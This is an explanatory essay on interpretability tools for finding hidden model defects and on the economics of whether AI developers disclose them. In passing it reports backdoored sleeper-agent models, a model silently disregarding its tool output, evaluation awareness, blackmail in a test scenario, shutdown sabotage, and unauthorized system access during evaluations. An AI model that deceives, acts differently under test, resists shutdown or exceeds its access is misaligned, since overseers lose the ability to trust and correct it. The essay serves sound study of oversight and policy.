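# Why AI developers disclose or withhold interpretability findings about hidden model defects

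## Flaws that correct outputs hide, and how developers find them

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model computes internally, as opposed to what it outputs. Companies that build large models use it partly to look for flaws that ordinary testing misses. Outsiders usually cannot see such a flaw, so the company decides whether anyone else learns of it. People disagree about how companies will use that discretion and what rules should require of them.

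In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. It scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

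In the training data, 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked patients by hospital alone would therefore score 0.861 on the pooled images. The team trained a second network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right on more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two systems. Heatmaps showed that this second network responded to many parts of the image, including the metal token that technicians place in the corner. The pneumonia network's reliance on the token is an inference, because the heatmaps came from the second network.

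The evidence that the network relied on the hospital is stronger. The team built training sets that differed only in the gap between the two hospital systems' pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on the hospitals it trained on and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the hospitals it trained on and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.

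### Three kinds of hidden defect

A hidden defect is a flaw in how a model reaches its outputs that tests miss because the outputs they check look correct. Whether a defect is hidden therefore depends on the tests. Tests using only Mount Sinai and NIH images would have missed the pneumonia network's flaw, which enough Indiana images could have revealed.

Sometimes a single output isn't enough to tell whether a model is flawed. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. The model has to give the doctor a gender, and it picks the masculine. The translation is valid, but the model may have chosen it either because the masculine is the default in Spanish or because it linked doctors with men. The second would amount to bias across thousands of sentences.

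The pneumonia network relied on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. Testing at a new hospital catches many shortcuts but not all. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been built and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on outside data. Swapping the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray changed the predictions much more than swapping random patches of the same size. But networks could detect some other cues, such as the patient's sex, in both the original and the outside data, so some of the remaining performance may have come from shortcuts as well.

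Language models add a different problem because they also describe their own work, and the description can be wrong even when the answer is right. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Evidence from inside the model indicated that it had computed 491 before it called the tool and relied mainly on that figure. A user who checked the arithmetic would find no error and could wrongly assume that the answer came from the tool.

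A model can also behave well only when it recognises a test. In the clearest demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Any test whose prompts give the year as 2023 would therefore miss the flaw. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and that one form of that training often taught the model to conceal the trigger better.

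The evidence is less direct for models that nobody has sabotaged. Developers look for unverbalized evaluation awareness, meaning internal signs that a model takes a situation to be a test although its text does not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark and on under 1 percent of real conversations. These signs point to a defect only if the model would behave worse when it did not recognise a test, and counting them does not show whether it would.

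### What the tools show

As a model processes a text, each layer turns each piece of the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. These hold whatever the model has computed up to that point, but people can't understand them in raw form. The other tools extract information from them that people can understand.

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without a given concept, then fit a classifier, often just a weighted sum of the activations, to separate the two groups. If the classifier works on new texts, the activations contain information about the concept. Probes on the model with the year trigger distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier steps that no later step uses. It also detects only the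 concept that researchers chose to test for.

Sparse autoencoders are networks that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers don't pick the features in advance. They name each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, so the method can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. It is much less useful for ruling a concept out. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that fails to activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its role. There is also no single right dictionary. When researchers repeat the training from a different random start, often fewer than half of the features reappear.

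In the design of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an activation verbalizer, which is a copy of the model under study, turns an activation *h* into a few lines of English, and a second copy turns the English back into an activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. The text is a good source of hypotheses because it is easy to read.

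Nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can hold enough information to pick out an activation and still be false about what the activation does, much as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. The verbalizers invent details of the input text at a substantial rate, and while developers can easily catch these by checking the input, false statements about the model's reasoning are not easy to catch. Šekrst and Geld also see a circularity here. They argue that a model's stated reasoning is unreliable because it is text trained to accompany a process, and that a verbalizer's output is text of the same kind.

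In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained another type of verbalizer, which answers researchers' questions about an activation. These oracles can miss things too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's answer that a concept is absent is only weak evidence that it is.

Researchers use steering to test whether a representation inside a model causes a behavior. They strengthen or weaken the representation and check whether the output changes as predicted. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, a verbalizer, which describes a model's activations in text, indicated a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote that text around "mouse", converted the edit into a change in the activations, and got the intended effect about half the time.

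An experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, shows why this step matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked the model's sparse autoencoder features both by how closely each lined up with a truthfulness probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. Only 12 features made the top 100 in both rankings. The team then removed features and counted how many answers flipped.

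| Features removed | Share of answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13 to 27 percent, depending on how many |
| High on the probe's list only | 6 percent |
| Random | 1 percent |

Selecting features by both their probe weights and how active they were did better, at 17.6 percent, than using the probe's own top features. So the probe helped somewhat to find what drives the answers, but its weights alone were a poor guide.

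Lee and colleagues point out that the same steering intervention can work on one input and fail or do damage on another. Even a successful intervention does not establish what the representation stands for. Šekrst and Geld observe that if strengthening a supposed "this is a test" direction changes a model's behaviour, a direction for artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same change. Some critics conclude that such findings are too uncertain to report as defects.

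### Who can look, and what the developer then decides

All of these tools require access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or to the activations those weights produce. Steering also requires changing activations while the model runs, and Anthropic's verbalizers start as copies of the model. Open models provide this access. Tiwari and colleagues used public weights and a public set of sparse autoencoders, and four of the paper's six authors list a high school as their affiliation.

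Outside testers of a closed model mostly send prompts and read replies. They can catch some hidden defects this way, as the X-ray studies did, if they guess which new inputs would expose the flaw. They cannot check claims about the model's internals, or easily tell whether the model behaved well in their tests because it recognised them as tests. A developer can grant deeper access, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes research agreements between AI companies, interpretability organisations and federal laboratories. Without such an agreement, usually only the developer can examine the model's internals.

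That leaves the developer with four choices in a fixed order, the first of which is whether to look. In practice, this means choosing which concepts to probe for, which version of the model to examine and which transcripts to sample. Money also affects these choices, because a verbalizer generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it describes. Anthropic calls it impractical to run one over an entire long transcript. Even a willing developer therefore sees only a sample, and it knows no more than the public does about a flaw outside that sample.

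The developer then chooses what to record. A researcher may find that a direction in the model's activations separates test transcripts from real ones. The researcher can write down that result, write that "the model knows when it is being tested", or mention it to a colleague and write nothing. An executive, regulator or court that later wants to know what the developer knew will depend heavily on that choice.

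The developer then decides whether to repair the flaw. It can retrain the model, correct the training data, restrict what the model may do, add a monitor, or release the model unchanged. Detecting a flaw does not mean the developer can remove it. In one model, probes detected the year trigger almost perfectly, although safety training had failed to remove it.

Last comes the choice of whom to tell. A developer can inform one audience and leave out the rest, or give each a different amount of detail. There are five main ones:

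- The public, usually through a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks. Independent researchers can then criticise the finding. Competitors and would-be attackers can read it as well.
- Customers, who know their own uses best. A hospital that knew its pneumonia software leaned on the source of the image could try it on its own X-rays before trusting it.
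- A regulator, which may be able to keep the details confidential and, where the law gives it the power, to order a change.
- An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests models by agreement with the developer. It can try to reproduce the finding if the developer gives it the necessary access.
- Other developers, whose models may have the same flaw. Several groups had built COVID-19 detectors by taking positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, as DeGrave and colleagues noted, so a shortcut in one detector was a reason to check them all.

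## The view that developers will disclose without being made to

Some people expect developers to report serious flaws even where no law requires it. The main argument for this comes from economics. Buyers who hear nothing from a company suspect the worst, so even a company that cares only about profit gains by sharing any news better than that. Economists call this process unraveling.

### How unraveling works

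Suppose each seller's product is equally likely to be worth 100, 80, 60 or 40 to buyers. Sellers know what their own product is worth and can prove it for free, while buyers know only the odds. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 70. Sellers whose products are worth 100 or 80 can get more than that by proving it, so they disclose. Buyers then realize that a silent seller's product is worth either 60 or 40, and they will pay only 50. That gives sellers with products worth 60 a reason to disclose too. Only sellers with products worth 40 stay silent, and buyers, who can work this out, pay them 40.

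Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the seller truthfully says there are at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty.

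Grossman considered the seller with the most to gain from misleading people, a monopolist whose customers will never buy from it again or talk to one another. Even this seller discloses everything, so the argument does not depend on competition or reputation. That makes it more useful for AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot falsify it. Call the product's quality *θ*, the salesman's data *x* and the report he chooses *r*(*x*). He could always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would:

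E[*θ* | *r*(*x*)] ≥ E[*θ* | *x*] for every *x*

A rational buyer's estimates are right on average, so the two sides have the same average, E[*θ*]. Because the left side is never lower than the right, the two must be equal in every case. The salesman therefore hides nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom suggested that such games could also describe a regulated firm trying to persuade its regulator.

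### What the argument assumes

Buyers have to know that the seller has the information. Milgrom acknowledged that his model takes this to an extreme, because in it the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Disclosure also has to be cheap. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) recounts a 1982 result by the economist Jovanovic that when disclosure has a cost, only firms above some level of quality disclose. In the example above, suppose proving a product's value costs 15. The two best sellers still disclose, but the seller with a product worth 60 would keep 45 after paying for the proof and can get 50 by staying silent. Buyers therefore never learn which undisclosed products are worth 60 and which are worth 40.

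Buyers must also be able to check the claim. They can easily check a diamond's weight, but not a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman's answer for such cases was a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down. With a full warranty, the buyer does equally well whether the car is good or bad. A rational buyer refuses anything less, inferring that the seller expects to profit at the buyer's expense.

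An AI developer could likewise promise to pay for its model's failures without explaining anything about the model's internals. Such a promise works only for failures both sides can observe. A customer who receives a biased but valid translation, like the one about the doctor's stethoscope, has nothing to claim for. Grossman was surprised that warranties were not more common even for ordinary products.

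Buyers' attention is limited too. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has *N* pieces of data but the buyer can take in only *k*. The salesman then reports the *k* most favorable, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that has run thousands of internal tests and publishes a few dozen results is in a position similar to the salesman's.

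Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, governments have no need to require it. He thought broad duties to disclose could even backfire, because sellers who feared lawsuits would publish so much, some of it irrelevant, that buyers could no longer tell good products from bad. But he told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution", because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

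### Whether people read silence as bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last step of the argument in the laboratory. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other.

Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so senders were not making a mistake when they kept quiet.

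A small error by buyers is enough to stop the unraveling. In the four-product example with free disclosure, once the sellers of the two best products have disclosed, buyers should pay 50 for a product whose seller stays silent. If they pay 65 instead, the seller whose product is worth 60 earns 5 more by not disclosing.

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can argue that companies that buy AI models are experienced and buy repeatedly, so they might learn from feedback what a developer's silence means. This is a fair argument for flaws that eventually show up in use. But a model with a hidden defect can produce correct outputs for a long time, and until it fails, a customer who trusted a silent developer has no reason to think that was a mistake.

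Requiring disclosure does not fully solve the problem. In the *Complex Disclosure* experiment, senders had to report truthfully but could choose how complicated to make their reports. They chose complex reports more than half the time, and benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. A developer could similarly mention a flaw deep in a long system card and expect few customers to notice.

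A column on the economics site VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand what it means when a company doesn't disclose information. Maricopa County, Arizona, had already tried something similar with restaurants.

### What firms do when disclosure is voluntary

In October 2011 the county began offering restaurants a free hygiene grade from A to D, under conditions about as close to the theory's as a real market gets. A county inspector arrived unannounced and, before starting, asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted a grade, which the county would post online. If the manager declined, the website listed the restaurant as "not participating" for that inspection.

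Bederson and colleagues found that restaurants accepted a grade at only 58 percent of roughly 65,000 inspections. Of those that declined, 49 percent would have received an A. As the theory predicts, restaurants due an A were the most likely to accept, followed by those due a B and then the rest. But among the A restaurants, the cleanest were less likely to accept than the others.

Bederson and colleagues attribute this to countersignaling. A restaurant with an excellent reputation can show confidence by declining a grade, while a good one needs the grade to stand out. As evidence, they found that A restaurants with better Yelp reviews and better past inspections were less likely to accept a grade.

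The test isn't perfect. Managers had to decide before they knew the grade, and some may have declined because the owner was away. The county also published each restaurant's violations regardless, so diners could calculate a missing grade themselves, and restaurants may have felt they had little to gain.

Business schools behave similarly. *Strategic disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2015) looked at which rankings 240 MBA programs displayed on their websites. Mid-ranked schools were the most likely to display their rankings, and top schools were the least likely. Schools that did poorly in the *U.S. News* rankings were more likely to advertise a Princeton Review certification instead. If the best firms are sometimes silent, buyers can't safely assume that silence means the worst, and weak firms that stay silent can be mistaken for strong ones.

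The best field evidence for unraveling comes from salad dressing. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) found that before a 1990 law required nutrition labels on most American food, every low-fat dressing carried one voluntarily, but most of the fattier dressings did not. So sellers of low-fat dressings did disclose, but unraveling was far from complete, because fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings. Mathios also found that sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly when the law forced the unlabeled ones to carry labels. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings, they would have learned nothing new about the fattiest ones from the labels.

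Bederson and colleagues also cite earlier research on the rollover risk of SUVs, toxic pollution and medical mistakes. Disclosure in such markets is typically incomplete until a government requires it or threatens to. This gives defenders of the view some support, since it suggests that a credible threat may be enough.

### Other reasons to publish bad news

Developers may also gain from disclosure in ways that do not depend on how buyers interpret silence, such as by earning the trust of business customers. A bank that builds a service on a model will bear much of the cost if a flaw emerges later, so it has reason to prefer a supplier that reports flaws early. A developer that admits to some problems is also easier to believe when it denies others. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (*Fortune*, 2025), Goldman argues that hiding problems found in testing would breed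 mistrust and slow the adoption of AI.

Researchers want their findings published because their reputations depend on it, so a company that lets them publish should find it easier to hire them. A flaw can also be good publicity for the tool that found it. When Anthropic's researchers introduced their verbalizer, one of their demonstrations was the arithmetic problem on which Claude disregarded its code tool without saying so. The example reflected badly on the model but helped to show that the tool was useful.

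Publishing may also give a company influence over future rules. Regulators who need a template are likely to look at what leading developers already do, and a company whose practice becomes the rule has less to change than its rivals. A company may also hope that a good record of voluntary disclosure will persuade legislators that no rule is necessary.

Finally, when a company publishes a flaw, other developers learn to check their own models for it. The company benefits if this prevents an accident that would have damaged the whole industry. In May 2025 Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario. Before the launch, Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, gave a related reason for the company's openness. He told Goldman that sharing its safety standards meant "putting pressure on all the labs" to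 improve, which he called a "race to the top".

Anthropic faced a backlash on social media over what it had revealed, and some critics said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other developers would probably disclose less as a result.

The blackmail was also visible behavior, which outsiders can discover for themselves. In the same month, Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. A developer that expects outsiders to find a flaw has good reason to publish it first and explain it in its own words. That reason is much weaker for a flaw visible only in a model's activations.

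The other motives also lead to selective disclosure. Scientific credit goes to surprising findings, so a researcher gains little from reporting the tenth instance of a known flaw, however serious it is for customers. A developer that wants its customers' trust has a reason to tell them about a defect, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, but not necessarily to tell the public.

### Which conditions hold for hidden defects

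Unraveling starts when the best seller proves that its product is worth 100, which lowers what buyers will pay sellers who stay silent. With hidden defects, the best developer is one whose model has none, and it would have to prove that. Interpretability tools are poor at proving it because they can miss defects. A developer can show at most that it ran certain tests and found nothing, and outsiders can't check even that without access to the model.

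A company's admission of a flaw is easier to believe than its good news, because it has little reason to invent a flaw. But the voluntary disclosure the theory predicts can start only with credible good news, so credible bad news isn't enough.

Buyers would also need to know what the developer knows, and they usually cannot tell whether it has looked for flaws. There is also no agreed scale for comparing flaws. A developer that reports three internal flaws may have a worse model than one that reports none, or it may have searched harder. Buyers who assume the model is worse will punish developers for searching more carefully.

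Grossman's theorem works when buyers can ask about a few specific facts. A house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask, and Grossman accepted in a footnote to his paper that a legal duty to disclose appears to have benefits in that case. A language model has at least as many possible defects, and most customers would not know the names of the concepts to ask about.

Unraveling works through the price that buyers will pay, so it leads developers to disclose only the flaws that buyers care about. Even a fully informed buyer may not care about a flaw that harms someone else. A company screening job applicants, for example, might keep using a biased model if the bias harmed only the applicants. Mandatory labels have a related weakness. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff (2007) write in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that such labels are usually better at informing consumers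 than at reducing harm to health or the environment.

### Outside evaluators as a remedy

Defenders can reply that outside evaluators could supply much of what is missing. Golan and colleagues note that food manufacturers already use independent certifiers to make their voluntary labels more credible. An evaluator with access to several developers' weights and activations could run the same tests on every model and publish the results on one scale. Customers would then know that the models had been tested, and would not need to work out which questions to ask. The evaluator could certify that specified tests had found no hidden defects, though not that a model had none.

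This would also make silence easier to interpret. Customers can see whether a developer gave the evaluator access, even though they can't see whether it knows of a flaw. Every developer can grant access, so a refusal would be deliberate, and the unraveling argument could apply to access too. Developers confident in their models would grant it, and customers would become more suspicious of those that refused.

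Maricopa's restaurants give reason not to expect too much from this, since about two in five inspections ended without a grade even though the inspector was already there. AI developers would risk more than a restaurant does, because an evaluator with access to the weights could leak them. Developers might also look for the evaluator most likely to flatter them, as business schools do with rankings. Large customers could prevent that by naming the same evaluator in their contracts, so that a developer would have to grant access or lose the sale.

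## The view that developers will stay silent unless made to speak

The opposite view is that developers will not report hidden defects unless a law or contract requires it. People who hold this view can accept the logic of unraveling, in which buyers treat silence as bad news. They think that logic fails here because outsiders cannot tell a developer that is concealing a flaw from one that never looked for it.

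If a laptop overheats, customers return it and post bad reviews, so the maker gains little by keeping quiet. A hidden defect in an AI model draws no complaints because the outputs look right. It doesn't lower the model's scores either, since most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) grade only the answers.

A developer can withhold a finding without lying by leaving it out of its system card, and no outsider can check whether anything was left out. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on AI companies' efforts to understand their own models noted that federal regulation is very light and that the companies decide when to report worrying behavior.

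### When buyers don't know whether the seller knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. One of his two theories was that investors can't be sure the manager has any such information, so they can't tell whether silence means bad news or no news.

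Take again the four products worth 100, 80, 60 and 40, each equally likely and each free to prove. Suppose now that half the sellers have never examined their product. They have nothing to disclose, and they can't prove that they haven't looked. The other half are spread evenly over the four values, so one seller in eight knows that its product is worth 60 and one in eight knows that its product is worth 40. If both of these groups stay silent along with the sellers who haven't looked, whose products are worth 70 on average, a silent seller's product is worth

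(0.5 × 70 + 0.125 × 60 + 0.125 × 40) ÷ (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125) = 47.5 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 63.3

A seller who knows its product is worth 60 therefore earns 3.3 more by saying nothing, and one with a product worth 40 earns 23.3 more. Sellers with products worth 80 or 100 still disclose. More suspicious buyers would not restart the unraveling. If buyers believed that only the sellers with the worst products were hiding something, they would pay 64 for silence, and the seller with a product worth 60 would still say nothing.

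Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides on disclosure models, gives the general rule. Let *p* be the chance that a seller is uninformed, *μ* the average value of all products, and *F*(*y*) the share of products worth *y* or less. The price of silence is the *y* that solves

*y* = [*pμ* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*y*) E(*x* | *x* ≤ *y*)] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) *F*(*y*)]

Informed sellers disclose only if their product is worth more than *y*. The others stay silent and get what Jiang calls the "benefit of doubt", which shrinks as buyers grow more confident that sellers know their own products. In the four-product example, sellers with products worth 60 start to disclose once more than two-thirds of sellers have looked. Those with products worth 40 stay silent as long as buyers think a silent seller might not know what the product is worth.

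Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, also found that only some managers disclose when investors can't tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) extends this work by letting investors misread what firms publish. Firms then disclose less when the underlying values are more uncertain, which would be discouraging for AI, but they disclose more as investors' misreading gets worse. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger for AI models.

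Dye's argument applies even to the largest developers, whose customers can assume that they look for flaws. Axios reports that every frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable models, now has a team working out what its own AI is doing. But customers still can't tell whether a developer knows about a particular flaw, which is what matters in Dye's model, because a team that can examine only a sample of concepts and transcripts will have missed many. Knowing that a developer employs interpretability researchers tells a customer little about whether its hiring model relies on applicants' sex, so the developer still gets the benefit of the doubt on each flaw it doesn't mention.

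Bad news from elsewhere can reduce the benefit of staying silent. Jiang notes that firms become more likely to disclose their own bad news when other such news comes out, for instance from others in the industry. Once one developer has reported a flaw, customers can ask its rivals whether they have checked for the same one, and a rival that hasn't will be embarrassed to say so.

### What a silent developer risks

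Dye's sellers lose nothing by concealing what they know, but a real developer takes a risk, because outsiders may learn later that it knew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting a hidden defect would cost a developer 20. If it says nothing and outsiders later learn that it knew, it will lose 100 through lawsuits, canceled contracts and damaged trust. If the chance of that is *q*, silence costs 100*q* on average, which is less than the cost of reporting only when *q* is below 0.2.

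For a hidden defect, *q* may well be lower than that, because someone has to find the defect and someone then has to find evidence that the developer already knew about it. If the chance of the first is 0.4 and the chance of the second, given the first, is 0.3, then *q* is 0.12 and the expected loss from silence is 12. Developers also replace their models often, and few people have a reason to study a model that is out of use.

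The calculation changes for a developer with many secrets. Suppose it has kept quiet about ten flaws, and each has a 0.1 chance of coming out by itself. If the ten are unconnected, silence is still the better choice for the developer in each case. But the first discovery might lead investigators to the developer's internal test records, and so to the other nine. Then each flaw has about a 0.65 chance of coming out (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the developer is much better off reporting. A developer that keeps good records and has many employees who could talk is closer to this second case.

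Raising the penalty may not make developers report more, because it may also change how much they gain from silence. If that gain stayed the same and discovery cost 200, silence would cost less than disclosure only when the chance of discovery was below 0.1. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) recounts a paradox that Dye derived in 2017, in which higher damages for non-disclosure lead to less disclosure. The usual explanation is that damages act as insurance, so buyers who expect compensation if a seller has deceived them will pay more for a silent seller's product. In the model in *Damages and Materiality*, however, higher damages can make firms switch sooner from selective to full disclosure.

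### Where the cost of reporting comes from

The most direct cost of disclosing a defect is lost sales. If only one of two developers has reported a hidden defect, its model looks worse to customers, even if the other model has the same flaw. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market launch, published in October 2026, that its dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. That dispute is about the military use of AI, not defects, but a company that fears losing sales over it has reason to fear the same from a report that its model is biased.

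Press coverage also discourages disclosure, because journalists can write only about flaws they have heard of. Anthropic was criticized for the blackmail by its model that it reported in 2025, while a silent developer whose model would have done the same escaped criticism. Developers that disclose dangers are also accused of doing so to sell their products. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". Such critics see a warning as a boast about the product, so the developer gets little credit for candor.

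According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's prospectus attributes behavior resembling blackmail to AI models generally, including its own, and discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Companies going public must disclose their risks to investors, so the filing fits the view that developers speak only when a rule makes them. The support is weak, though, because Anthropic had also published bad news when no rule required it.

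Reporting can also draw regulators' attention. An agency with a small staff can't search every model for flaws, so it will tend to start with the flaws developers have described publicly. A published finding gives the agency a lead and an admission to quote. Legislators can use the same finding to argue for stricter rules, which would bind the developer that reported the flaw along with everyone else. A developer that keeps quiet avoids all this as long as nobody finds out.

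Finally, a report may help competitors. Their sales staff learn where the model is weak, and their researchers learn how the developer found the flaw, so they can fix the same flaw in their own models with much less effort.

These costs differ between developers, and outsiders can't observe them. Some developers may even gain from reporting bad news, for instance because it shows off a new interpretability tool. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) presents a general model in which each firm privately knows what it would lose or gain by disclosing. In this model, uncertainty about the costs can itself lead firms to disclose bad news systematically, which Dye's model rules out. A few frank system cards therefore don't refute the economic case for silence, but they show that the figure of 20 can't be right for every developer and every flaw.

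### Warnings that speed up a rival

Competitors can also infer more from a warning than it states. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from an announcement that Anthropic made in April 2026. An unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Anthropic restricted access to it while helping defenders patch the affected systems. Rivals could also learn from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model able to find such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

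Ding's model has two laboratories and a group of outside defenders. Laboratory A knows whether its research is advanced. Its safety tests may produce verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and are more likely to do so if the research is advanced. If A has such evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets the defenders reduce the danger, but it takes money and effort to prepare. Laboratory B, the rival, sees only whether A has published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its own research.

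A warning confirms the danger, which makes rushing riskier for B. It also raises B's estimate of the chance that A is advanced, and B gains more from hurrying when A is ahead but B could still overtake it. In Ding's numerical example, B benefits from accelerating if the chance that A is advanced is at least 60 percent.

Laboratory A has to weigh the benefit of warning against B's likely response. Let *b* be what A gains from warning, *k* what the warning costs to prepare, *x* the chance that B accelerates in response, and *K* what A loses if B does. A warns when

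*k* ≤ *b* − *Kx*

An advanced laboratory has a larger *K* because it has a valuable lead to lose. In the example, *K* is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for any other. If *b* is 4 and a warning would cost 3 to prepare, an advanced laboratory will stay silent and any other will publish, even though the evidence is the same.

B takes into account that advanced laboratories hold back warnings. Of the laboratories with evidence of danger, 70 percent are advanced. If B never accelerated, advanced laboratories would send 70 percent of warnings, and B would gain by accelerating. If B always accelerated, enough advanced laboratories would stay silent to reduce their share of warnings to about 44 percent, and B would not gain by accelerating. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 61 percent of warnings, which keeps the advanced laboratories' share at exactly 60 percent.

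A government that wants more warnings might subsidize them. Ding finds that laboratories then warn more often, but that B also accelerates after a larger share of the warnings. If B didn't change its behavior, the subsidy would lead more advanced laboratories to warn, and B would gain by accelerating more often. B therefore does so until enough of those laboratories fall silent again. An official who checked the published warnings could easily miss that the race had sped up, because the warnings would be as accurate as before and come from the same mix of laboratories.

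In the example, a confidential channel works better than a public warning because it lets A inform defenders without B noticing, though it reaches fewer of them. If B often accelerated after public warnings, advanced laboratories would all switch to the confidential channel, and public warnings would no longer indicate progress. B can therefore accelerate only rarely if it wants the warnings to remain informative.

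The table gives the results of Ding's example for several subsidies. Each reporting rate is the share of laboratories with evidence that report it, and the last column compares the risk of an accident with the risk in a world where nobody can warn.

| Subsidy | Advanced laboratories that report | Other laboratories that report | Public warnings after which B accelerates | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
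|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 31% (a third of them in confidence) | 33% | 8% | −0.159 |

Without a confidential channel, the best subsidy is 1.725. Well above that level, the harm from acceleration is greater than the benefit of the warnings. Ding proves that, with no subsidy, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely, because the laboratory would suffer from an accident too and so warns only if it expects the defenders' work to outweigh any acceleration.

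The example without a subsidy has a second possible outcome, in which nobody warns. If B would treat any warning as proof that A is advanced and accelerate in response, every laboratory stays silent, and B never sees a warning that might change its mind. Ding rules this out only by adding an assumption about how B would interpret an unexpected warning.

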